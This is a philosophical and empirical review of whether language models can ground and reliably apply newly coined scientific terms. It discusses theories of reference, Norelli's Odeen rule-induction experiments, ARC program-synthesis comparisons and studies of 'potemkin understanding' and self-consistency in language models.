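In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) show how a machine without intentions could still produce meaningful text. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet. They argue that a language model's new sentences can also derive their meaning from human text. The model takes its words from that text and reliably produces intelligible sentences because the text it learned from was intelligible.

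None of this gives "factor K" a meaning, because nobody used the term before the agent did. The agent is the closest thing to an expert on factor K, so it has no one to defer to.

Lederman and Mahowald describe a related difficulty they call the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably no earlier text used it that way. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if these explain its behavior well, so they should count the example as evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald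 do not measure how reliably models can use invented names to refer. "Factor K" is also a harder case than "Marion Starlight", because the model already knew another name for Robespierre.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that writers on grounding have confused five different relations. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, as when "football" evokes kicking, and relational grounding connects it to other words. In communicative grounding, speakers make sure that they are talking about the same thing. Epistemic grounding connects words to entries in a store of knowledge, such as a medical database. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the last four relate representations to other representations, which leaves open how any of them connects to the world, and they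 make the same objection to Harnad's solution. They argue that only referential grounding would solve the vector grounding problem, their name for the version of Harnad's problem that applies to systems that compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

Their account of referential grounding comes from theories of how brain states represent things. To represent something, a state must carry information about it through a causal connection, and the system must use that information. The state must also have gained the function of carrying that information through selection or learning. This last condition makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke doesn't have that function. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect real edges, so they misrepresent what is there when an illusion sets them off.

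Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet these conditions. A model is causally connected to things in the world through the people who wrote its training text, just as most of us are connected to enriched uranium through other people. The function can come from training on human preferences, because when raters prefer accurate answers, training favors internal states that track the facts. The two philosophers also argue, more cautiously, that learning to predict text can have this effect in limited domains, and cite studies of networks' internal workings. On their account, reference depends on a model's history, so an untrained model's words would refer to nothing even if random initialization happened to give it exactly the same weights as a trained one.

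*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the objection that it is unclear what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would at least give an AI scientist a standard of error. If a state of the system has the function of tracking factor K, that state is wrong when it responds to something else, whether or not the system understands anything.

No training run rewarded a model for tracking factor K, so selection would have to happen during the investigation. The agent might try several formulas for estimating K from gene activity and keep the one that best predicts new samples. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that even a short history of learning can begin to establish a function, and that a model may adapt to a task that appears only in its prompt. But their theory concerns a network's internal states, and the agent may have saved its formula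 in a notebook. If so, whether the formula helps ground what the agent writes about K depends on whether the notebook is part of the agent.

### Whether models solve the problem or avoid it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways a person can get from a query to claims about the world: consulting reliable texts and interpreting them, or prompting a model and interpreting its output. Let *B* be the set of propositions that an ideally capable person could draw from the texts, and *A* the set that the user draws from the model's answer. The answer is sound if *A* ⊆ *B*, and any proposition in *A* but not in *B* is a hallucination. For instance, if the texts say that photosynthesis needs light, carbon dioxide and water, an answer that lists only the first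 two is sound but incomplete, while one that also lists soil contains a hallucination.

People can also experience the world directly, while the model has only text that people have connected to the world, and a human user has to interpret its output. Floridi and his coauthors therefore call its competence parasitic. They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles rest on bodily experience and social norms, which a model lacks. Their reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière is that any tracking inside the model depends on connections that people made. Tools don't change this, in their view, because search results and code output are just more content for the model to process.

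The claim about factor K is a problem for this analysis whether or not measurements count as content. If they don't, the claim is in *A* but not in *B*, because no existing text supports it. It is then a hallucination, as any new discovery would be. If measurements do count, as their remark about tools implies, an ideal reader could infer the claim from the data, and it would be sound. But they define content as something human authors write, and no author has already connected these measurements to factor K.

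Floridi and colleagues offer a possible answer when they argue that a robot's camera or sensor supplies only digital representations, not the experience that people have. But astronomers also learn about distant galaxies from digital representations. The remaining difference is that astronomers have experienced other things, and it is hard to see why that should affect whether "factor K" has a meaning. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a richer connection between sensing and acting could be enough.

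The physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) agrees in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that models can refer only derivatively, but objects to treating reference as a hook between one word and one thing. Nobody can inspect such a hook in another person. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, recognize it under other descriptions, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile, and argues that training can reproduce parts of it as stable numerical relations, but only if the pattern recurs in many contexts.

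Since "factor K" doesn't recur in the training text, a model cannot have learned a profile for it in this way. At most, it could assemble one from the profiles of "gene", "cause" and other familiar words. But Rhee's public signs of reference are easy to turn into tests. The agent should be able to recognize K in samples from another hospital, distinguish it from the effects of age, and retract a claim about it after a convincing correction.

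### Three ways to give "factor K" a meaning

The agent could define factor K in words it already has, such as "whatever makes these twelve genes more active in these samples". If externalists are right, the agent can borrow the meanings of all those words. But the definition doesn't describe the cause, so it gives the agent no way to recognize K in a new sample, where something else might have made the genes active. The agent could instead define a sample as having factor K when the average activity of the twelve genes exceeds some threshold, which a few lines of Python could check. But then the report that factor K raises the genes' activity would explain almost nothing, because having factor K would just mean that the genes are highly active.

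A definition that describes a cause may also fit nothing that exists. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter closer to the sun, and astronomers searched there for a planet they called Vulcan. He had already predicted Neptune correctly from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But there was no Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, "Vulcan" was still meaningful, because astronomers could reason about the planet's mass and orbit. A theory that ties meaning to reference has more trouble explaining what those astronomers were talking about. A research agent that posits hidden causes will sometimes name something that doesn't exist, as they did.

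Experiments could connect the term "factor K" to the cause itself. The agent might have technicians store fresh samples in different freezers, measure hormone levels, and add the hormone to cultured tendon cells. If the twelve genes respond to the hormone and the freezers make no difference, the agent can apply the term to the hormone, which is close to a baptism in Kripke's sense. The agent can also discover its past mistakes. For example, some donors may have plenty of the hormone but little activity in the twelve genes because a drug suppresses the response, and the agent's old formula would have classified them as lacking factor K.

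How to describe this correction depends on the theory of meaning. In Norelli's formalism, replacing the interpreter changes the language, so "factor K" then refers to a different phenomenon. An externalist would say the agent was talking about the same thing all along and has learned to recognize it better, as chemists did with water. Scientists need to be able to describe corrections in the externalist's way, because otherwise nobody could discover that they had been misapplying their own term. So an agent's interpretation is better understood as its current way of recognizing K than as what makes the term mean K.

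The agent does not have to operate the instruments itself. If a technician measures the hormone and types in the result, the causal connection passes through the technician, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such indirect connections.

Finally, biologists might read the report, look for the cause and begin to use "factor K" among themselves, and later agents could then defer to them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have defended a theory on which a machine's words can get their meaning from how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with other ways human intentions might give a machine's output meaning. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. A language model's makers, the people who rate its answers or the user who writes the prompt might supply a similar intention. Lederman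 and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising source, but object that wind could blow sand into the shape of an English sentence, which a reader would understand just as well even though it would mean nothing.

Adoption also has a practical drawback. Suppose the agent's pattern came from the freezer, but the biologists read "factor K" as the name of a hormone and look for one. If they find a hormone that affects the same genes, "factor K" will have a clear and useful meaning, but nobody will have learned that the freezer caused the pattern.

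### Which theories require an interpretation of the agent's own

| Position | Does the agent need its own interpretation of "factor K"? | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Yes, but no program could supply understanding | Causal powers like those of a brain; behavior is not enough |
| Harnad | Yes, connected to what it senses | Picking out affected samples from measurements without human help |
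| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It needs intentions, and an interpreter alone would not supply them | Signs that it intends the term for one thing and not another |
| Piantadosi and Hill | In part: it must reason with the term but need not recognize K | The inferences it draws, and how its internal states relate |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | No, if the term has the right history | How someone introduced the term and how it spread |
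| Cappelen and Dever | No | How readers would understand the report |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Largely: it needs states that track K | States that carry information about K, that the agent uses, and that learning selected for this |
| Floridi and colleagues | It needs its own experience of the world | More than instrument readings; how much more is in dispute |
| Rhee | Largely, as shown in its use of the term | Recognizing K in new samples, distinguishing it from other causes, accepting correction |

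Harnad, Rhee, and Coelho Mollo and Millière come closest to Norelli's view, although none of them sets out to say what research requires. The externalists are furthest from it. Yet even if they are right about meaning, an agent needs more than a meaningful term to investigate factor K. Because biologists adopted the term, the agent's report could refer to the hormone even if the agent could not tell whether a new sample supports its hypothesis. The agent would then have to leave that judgment to a colleague or to a program someone else wrote.

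## A small-world experiment with learned and fixed interpreters

Norelli and colleagues compared systems that judge their own explanations with systems that leave the judging to a program someone else wrote. They used Odeen, an artificial world modeled on the board game Zendo. In Zendo, one player invents a secret rule about arrangements of colored pieces and the others try to work it out. Zendo players can build arrangements to test their ideas, as AI agents do in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), but Odeen players get only a fixed set of examples.

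An arrangement in Odeen, which Norelli and colleagues call a structure, is a row of six positions. Each position is empty or holds one of six pieces: a block, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down, in red or blue. That makes 7⁶ = 117,649 possible structures.

The rules come from a small formal language that looks like clumsy English. It has 14 ways to describe an object, from "red" to "blue pyramid pointing down", and seven quantities, such as "zero", "at least 1" and "exactly 2". Combining them gives 98 simple rules. Joining two simple rules with "and" or "or" gives 19,208 more, and another 5,488 relate two objects, as in "at least 2 red touching blue pyramid pointing down". The total is 24,794 rules, though many are equivalent to others.

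For training, the networks received up to 1,438 rules, each with up to 10,000 structures labeled 1 or 0 according to whether they followed the rule. The rules were uninterpreted strings, with no indication that "red" had to do with color, and any other symbols would have worked just as well. The test consisted of 1,132 new games, none with a rule equivalent to a training rule. In each game, a system saw 32 labeled structures and had to label 1,176 others.

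### One game

In one test game the hidden rule was "at least 2 pyramid pointing down". The table below shows a shortened version of that game, with six invented structures instead of 32. It uses a notation from Norelli's thesis, in which A and V are red pyramids pointing up and down, B is a red block, lowercase letters are the same pieces in blue, and a dot is an empty position. The last three columns show the labels that three possible rules would assign.

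| Structure | True label | "at least 1 pyramid pointing down" | "at least 2 pyramid" | "at least 2 pyramid pointing down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `V.v.B.` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `V.a.B.` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `vv....` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Vb....` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `.BVbV.` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `B.b..A` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct labels | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The top two structures differ only in the direction of the blue pyramid, but they have different labels, so direction must matter. Experienced Zendo players often look for such pairs, and Norelli and colleagues chose the first ten structures in every test game that way. Six structures are not enough to determine the rule in this game, because "exactly 2 pyramid pointing down" also fits them all. The label of a structure with three such pyramids would show which of the two rules is correct. In the test games, the researchers chose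 the other 22 structures so that only one rule, in one wording or another, fit all 32.

A player who has found the rule can label new structures. `Av.V.b` follows it, and `Aa.V.b` does not.

### Proposing and checking explanations

Norelli and colleagues called their system a Critical Rationalist Network, after the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people make conjectures and then criticize them. It consists of two neural networks trained separately on the same games.

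The conjecture generator takes 32 labeled structures and outputs a string. It was trained to output each game's rule from random samples of that game's structures. The learned interpreter predicts whether a string holds for a single structure.

In a test game, the system works as follows:

1. The generator proposes 300 conjectures.
2. The interpreter applies each of them to all 32 structures, which takes 9,600 judgments.
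3. The system keeps the conjecture that gets the most labels right.
4. The interpreter applies that conjecture to the 1,176 new structures.

The networks' weights stay the same throughout the game, so the system keeps or drops each conjecture as a whole string and never adjusts one to fit a new observation. In the game above, it found the hidden rule word for word.

The researchers compared it with two models that predict labels directly. The "radical empiricist" takes the 32 labeled structures and a new structure, and outputs a label for the new one. It is given no rules, even in training. The "conscious empiricist" also learns to output the rule, which the researchers hoped would improve its labels. But its labels don't depend on the rule it outputs, so the rule and the labels may not match. In the same game, it produced "at least 1 pyramid touching touching" and labeled 76% of the new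 structures correctly.

### What the explanations added

The main results come from training on 1,438 rules with 1,000 structures each.

| | Critical Rationalist Network | Conscious empiricist | Radical empiricist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules recovered | 77.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% |
| Explanations equivalent to the true rule | 73.7% | 3.5% | gives none |
| New structures labeled correctly | 98.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

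A system counts as recovering a rule if its labels for the new structures are closer to the true rule's labels than to those of any rule that labels them differently. Counting correct labels would be too lenient, because a system can get most of them right with the wrong rule. In one game, the Critical Rationalist Network got 95% of the labels right this way. The true rule was "exactly 1 pyramid pointing up touching red pyramid pointing down", and the network chose the same rule with the two pyramids swapped. The two rules give different labels when, for instance, a red pyramid pointing down has an upward-pointing pyramid on each side.

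An explanation counts as equivalent if it labels all 117,649 structures the same way as the true rule. In another game, the true rule was "at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up" and the network answered "zero blue or at most 1 blue pyramid pointing up". These are equivalent because a structure with no blue pieces already satisfies the true rule.

The large gap between 77.7% and 22.5% depends on the Critical Rationalist Network's ability to propose many explanations and discard those that do not fit, not simply on putting an explanation between the data and the prediction. With 10,000 structures per training rule and only ten conjectures per game, the network recovered 35% of the rules, the same as the conscious empiricist. With 300 conjectures it recovered 81%. A model that predicts labels directly has no separate hypothesis to discard. Taking 300 strings from the conscious empiricist instead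 of one did not help, because the true rule was not among its more likely outputs.

Norelli and colleagues also removed the generator and had the learned interpreter check all 24,794 rules. This recovered 99% of the hidden rules but took 48 seconds per game instead of 0.8. So when the full system failed, it was usually because the generator had not produced the right string, which the interpreter would have identified as correct.

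To test whether the system could combine familiar words in a new way, the researchers removed "exactly 2" and the equivalent "at least 2 … and at most 2 …" from the training rules, but kept "exactly 1", "at least 2" and "at most 2". Of the 72 test rules that contained "exactly 2", the Critical Rationalist Network recovered 40%, the conscious empiricist 4% and the radical empiricist none. This is good evidence that the network had learned something about "exactly" and "2" separately, but 40% is only about half its success rate on the test as a whole, even though both words had appeared in the training rules.

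In a stricter variant, the system answers "unknown" unless a conjecture fits all 32 structures. It found the correct explanation in 861 games and answered "unknown" in the other 271. The ordinary version found 880, so the stricter one gave 19 fewer correct answers but about 250 fewer wrong ones. A working scientist would welcome that result, but would not have the guarantee these games provided that only the right rule will fit.

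Explanations also helped only when the system was trained on enough of them. With 500 training rules and 100 structures per rule, the radical empiricist recovered 11.7% of the rules and the Critical Rationalist Network 10.9%.

### Replacing the learned interpreter

None of these comparisons directly tests Norelli's case against fixed interpreters, since a system with a fixed interpreter could also propose 300 explanations and discard the bad ones. Norelli and colleagues therefore ran the Critical Rationalist Network again with a fixed interpreter, the handwritten program that had labeled all the data. That program defines what the rules mean and so makes no mistakes on them, so one might expect this version to win every time.

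| Training rules | Structures per rule | Rules recovered, learned interpreter | Rules recovered, fixed interpreter | Learned interpreter's accuracy when given the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,438 | 10,000 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 99.7% |
| 1,438 | 1,000 | 77.7% | 75.4% | 100.0% |
| 1,438 | 100 | 40.2% | 40.6% | 98.7% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 35.4% | 37.7% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 31.9% | 33.6% | 92.4% |
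| 500 | 100 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 92.0% |

The learned interpreter did better in three conditions and worse in three. The largest difference was 2.3 percentage points, or 26 games, and both versions averaged 46% over the six conditions. The researchers give one score per condition without a margin of error, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The learned interpreter can outperform the fixed one because the generator sometimes proposes strings that break the grammar's rules. For example, the fixed interpreter cannot process "at least one pointing up", because the grammar allows "pointing up" only after "pyramid". The learned interpreter applied it correctly, since pyramids are the only pieces in Odeen that point. It also handled "pyramid blue" in place of "blue pyramid", and "at least one two pyramid pointing up", by ignoring the "one".

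The learned interpreter's own mistakes reduce this advantage. At 92% accuracy, it will on average mislabel two or three of the 32 structures even when the conjecture is right, and a false conjecture may then score higher. Norelli and colleagues think such errors outweigh the benefit of tolerance when the interpreter is inaccurate. That fits two of the three conditions with 500 rules, but in the last row the learned interpreter slightly outperformed the fixed one even though it was at its least accurate. The interpreter learned the language better when it saw more rules, but with 500 rules its accuracy stayed at about 92% whether it saw 100 or 10,000 structures for each.

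### How much the near tie supports the thesis

Tolerating bad grammar helps in finding rules, but it may not help in explaining them. With 1,000 structures for each of 1,438 rules, the version with the learned interpreter recovered 77.7% of the rules, but only 73.7% of its explanations were equivalent to the true rule according to the fixed interpreter. In about 45 games, it labeled the structures well enough but reported a string that was wrong or ungrammatical in the language it was supposed to use. The version with the fixed interpreter recovered 75.4%, and it could succeed only with grammatical strings. If an explanation has to work for others who speak the language, the fixed interpreter probably did slightly better in this condition.

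Most English speakers would still understand some of the broken strings, such as "at least one pointing up", if they could see the pieces. But "at least one two pyramid pointing up" could mean at least one or at least two, and the reader can't tell which word the network ignored. Norelli holds that knowledge must be transmissible, so this ambiguity should count against the learned interpreter.

There are also simpler ways to get most of the benefit. An engineer could restrict the generator to grammatical strings, or add a line to the fixed interpreter that treats "pointing up" as "pyramid pointing up". The experiment compared a learned interpreter with a fairly strict fixed one.

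The comparison was unfair to the learned interpreter too. The fixed interpreter had supplied the training labels and also decided which answers were correct, so the learned one could at best match it on grammatical rules. It nearly did, which is impressive because it started with meaningless strings and worked out a small language from examples. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire an interpreter this way, at least in a world this small.

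Odeen was a poor test of whether a machine must do so, because somebody had already written a fixed interpreter for it. A learned interpreter is most useful where nobody can write a fixed one, as with CLIP and photographs of dogs. The experiment also did not test whether a system can revise its interpretation.

### Explanations in less tidy worlds

The large gain from explanations does not appear in every task. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) compared two ways of using verbal descriptions to classify images. One model, from earlier work by Jacob Andreas and colleagues, generated descriptions of a new category, kept the one that best matched the example images and used it to classify further images. The other learned to produce descriptions in training but classified new images without them, much like the conscious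 empiricist. On simple colored shapes the two were about equal, at 66.6% and 67.3%. On photographs of birds, the model that relied on its descriptions scored 54.0%, a model trained without any language scored 58.0%, and the model that used descriptions only in training scored 61.2%.

Norelli and colleagues reply that the task with shapes is easier than theirs. The results may also differ because every game in Odeen has a short rule that is exactly right, whereas no short sentence picks out all the photographs of one bird species and no others. Some of the generated descriptions were also plainly false.

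Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, made a closer comparison on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out from a few pairs of colored grids how to transform another grid. They trained two models of the same design on the same puzzles. One wrote up to 2,048 Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The other predicted the answer directly. With the better of two training sets, the program-writing model solved 18.8% of the puzzles and the direct model 15.3%. With the other set, the direct model was slightly ahead. Most of the puzzles solved by one model were not solved by the other. Programs were better for exact computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction was better for fuzzy visual concepts. By that division, Odeen suits explicit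 rules, because it involves counting and the use of "and" and "or". Unlike Odeen, ARC also doesn't guarantee that only the right rule will fit the examples, and about 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples gave a wrong answer on the test grid.

Language models have since allowed learned and fixed interpreters to be compared outside Odeen, because the same model can propose a rule in English and then apply it. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 was good at proposing rules but often could not apply them. In a task about translating commands from an invented language, a conventional parser, which served as the fixed interpreter, solved more than 80% of the problems using GPT-4's rules. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, it solved almost none.

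Two years later, the programmer Jeremy Berman replaced Python with English instructions, which other copies of the model carried out. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that Python programs for the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 had become unwieldy and brittle. His system scored 29.4%, then a record. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% on the public puzzles with rules in Python, but most of that improvement came from a stronger model, which scored 88% without the method. Imbue's trial of rules written only in English is better evidence on the choice of language. Those rules brought no significant gain and cost much more to run. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces another set of grid puzzles, also uses code, on the grounds that rules in English are often ambiguous or inconsistent, though it acknowledges that some of its rules are hard to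 write as programs.

Using Python does not remove the need for interpretation. In one of Imbue's puzzles, every example has a red line dividing the grid, but one test grid has a yellow line and another a green one. A person sees at once that the color doesn't matter. A program that looks for red will fail, because the Python interpreter runs it exactly as written. Imbue's system therefore has a language model judge whether each program is likely to work on the test grids, and rewrites programs that do badly. The model, rather than Python, determines what should count as a dividing line.

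*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of interpreter more deliberately. Each of its system's hypotheses consists of an English description and a Python program. The system favors short descriptions and programs that match the evidence. It played Zendo with experiments, which Odeen leaves out, and chose the arrangements it expected to be most informative about its current hypotheses. Its pattern of mistakes was closer to that of human players than a language model's was. However, the researchers dropped the program for a shopping assistant, which had to judge whether a particular shampoo fitted a customer's answer to a question. Python generally could not express that judgment, so they left it to the language model.

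## Tests of whether language models can apply new and familiar terms

Leaving the judgment about a shampoo to a language model makes sense only if the model applies words reliably. To find out whether models do, Norelli and his coauthors turned Odeen into a multiple-choice quiz, the Symbol Interpretation Task. It became part of BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for testing language models.

### The Symbol Interpretation Task

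In the quiz, a structure is a row of six emojis. Each question opens with a key to what the emojis stand for, such as a red circle, a blue square, a red triangle pointing down or an empty space. Two structures and five sentences follow, and the model has to choose the sentence that fits both. Suppose one structure contains one yellow square and two blue circles, and the other contains two yellow squares and one blue circle. "There are at most two yellow squares" fits both, while "There are exactly two blue circles" fits only the first.

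This is the job of an interpreter in Norelli's sense. The model does not have to invent an explanation. The prompt supplies the key and the sentences are in English, so the model, unlike the networks in Odeen, also does not have to work out a language from examples.

The quiz has five versions, each with a different kind of key.

| Version | What the key does | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
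| Plain | Describes the red square emoji as "a red square" | Read the scene, count and apply ordinary words |
| Agnostic, emoji side | Describes an unrelated emoji as "a red square" | Attach a familiar phrase to an arbitrary symbol |
| Agnostic, name side | Describes the red square emoji as "a X Y" | Use a placeholder as if it were a word |
| Tricky | Spells the names backward, with "der" for "red" | Learn a name while using another skill |
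| Adversarial | Gives an emoji a meaning that clashes with its usual one | Set aside a meaning it already has |

Norelli expected the adversarial version to be the hardest. He also planned to compare the tricky version with the name-side one. If a model could handle "X Y" but not "der", it would apparently be unable to use its skill at reversing words while learning what a symbol stands for. He considers this flexibility essential for an AI scientist, since people who are fluent with symbols know that meanings are conventions they can change.

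None of the models did well enough for these comparisons to be useful. Guessing gives 20%, and the three sizes of Google's PaLM scored 19.0%, 19.9% and 21.9%. GPT-3 and the other models also scored about as well as guessing, and no model did significantly better than guessing on any of the five versions.

Human raters averaged 36.8% on the Symbol Interpretation Task, and the best scored 100%. Norelli's thesis describes the task as "fully solved by humans", which is true only of the best raters. Someone who knew the answer to one question in five and guessed the rest would average 36%. Still, people did unusually well on this task compared with the models. The largest PaLM model beat the average rater on 17 of the 24 BIG-bench tasks in Norelli's comparison, and the raters had their largest lead on the Symbol Interpretation Task.

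A score at chance on the plain version doesn't show whether the models misread the emojis, miscounted them or misapplied "at most". The result is also old. PaLM came out in 2022, and BIG-bench has since become too easy to separate the best models. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models already scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 of BIG-bench's more difficult tasks. The Symbol Interpretation Task is not one of the 23, so that figure is only indirect evidence about it. But some newer models can discover an unstated rule about colored pieces from text descriptions, so they can probably pick the correct rule from a list of five.

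### Giving a familiar symbol a new meaning

In 2006 astronomers changed the definition of "planet", and Pluto stopped being one. A language model has to use the new definition even though most of the texts it was trained on use the old one. The adversarial key requires a similar adjustment with emojis. When a scientist revises a term, everyone who reads the next paper has to do the same.

Two of the tasks that Kazemi and colleagues wrote to replace BIG-Bench Hard involve changes of this sort. In one, the model sorts words by an alphabet in which *r* and *p* are swapped, so "road" comes before "quiet" and "quiet" before "past", the reverse of the usual order. A model could repeat the new rule perfectly and still sort by the old one.

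The other task defines new arithmetic operations. For example, *a* @ *b* equals (*a* − *b*) × *b* if another new operation on the same numbers gives a result below 2, and (*b* − *a*) × *a* otherwise. So 5 @ 3 is either 6 or −10. Because "@" has no usual meaning in arithmetic, the model only has to learn a new meaning, while in the sorting task it also has to suppress a familiar one. Kazemi and colleagues treat learning a new meaning and suppressing a familiar one as separate skills. For the harder skill, reasoning against strong prior beliefs, they cite McKenzie and colleagues' 2023 finding of "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

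That result would be awkward for AI scientists if it held for scientific terms, because larger models generally learn more from the texts that use a term in its old sense. But it concerns models from 2023 or earlier, and the newer scores don't settle whether newer models have the same problem. In early 2025 the best reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) averaged 44.8% on the new benchmark, and the best model without such training averaged 9.8%. These averages cover all 23 tasks, most of which don't redefine anything, and they are harmonic means, which the worst tasks pull down sharply. Kazemi and colleagues had also made each task harder until two reference models scored below 70% on it.

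A model can avoid interpreting symbols itself by writing code to evaluate them. Kazemi and colleagues tried to make a logic task harder by lengthening expressions such as "(not True) or False", but a reference model kept getting them right, however long they were, because it was writing a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. They then replaced some of the *True*s and *False*s with statements in words or mathematics, which the model had to judge before Python could combine them. A research agent divides the work in the same way when it writes the line of Python for "marks".

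In all these tests, a person tells the model the new meaning. A model that succeeds can follow someone else's revision of a term, as any reader of scientific papers must. The AI scientist in Norelli's thesis would also have to notice from its own observations that a term needs revising.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Models can also misapply terms that nobody has redefined. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. It then failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme, but correctly said that its words did not rhyme when asked. The researchers named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

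Their framework resembles Norelli's. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that takes a string, such as a definition or an example, and returns 1 if the string is a valid use of the concept and 0 if not. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and people who lack it tend to go wrong in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can discover the mistake with one or two questions. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer without error. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its *f* differs from *f*\* on other strings.

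One study used definitions as an initial test of understanding, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts it had defined correctly, each model then had to classify examples, write examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. Doctoral students in economics wrote the game theory examples. For the psychological biases, behavioral scientists labeled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

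The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified slightly more than a quarter of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The differences between models were large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the writing tasks, and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects to the comparison with people, pointing out that students often memorize definitions and typical problems and pass exams without understanding much. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the whole test to a group of people.

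The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets 90% of such questions right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

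The human comparison matters less for an AI scientist. If an agent can define "marker gene" but misclassifies a quarter of the genes it examines, biologists will not care that some students do the same. It matters more whether the failures come from a poor grasp of the concept, since a model might know what a slant rhyme is but be bad at producing one. Classification comes closest to testing an interpreter alone, because the model only has to decide whether the word applies. The seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, classified much better than guessing but much worse than their definitions would lead one to expect.

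### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misapplies a term may have a stable but mistaken interpretation of it, or no stable interpretation. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write either an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own text and asked whether the concept applied. Models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates ranging from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. It is hard to say that GPT-4o had a stable interpretation of the concepts it contradicted itself about.

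Their other automatic test is harder to interpret. A model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes related questions, answers them and then grades its own answers. One model wrote about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. Models gave an unexpected grade in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the model must have erred either in answering or in grading. But an error doesn't always show misunderstanding, because someone who knows what a cousin is can still miscount generations.

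Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the idea to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to 491 concepts from subjects such as medicine and finance. They measured how well a model's examples of a concept agreed with its later judgments of them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for deliberately invalid ones. The midpoint is 0.78, which equals the previous year's 11% rate of self-contradiction when converted to this scale. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure a trend, but it gives no reason to think that newer models have solved the problem.

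These tests need no answer key, which makes them easy to run on hundreds of concepts but leaves some results ambiguous. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. If one of the original options is still right after the rewrite, the model is correct to choose it, but the test counts that choice as inconsistent.

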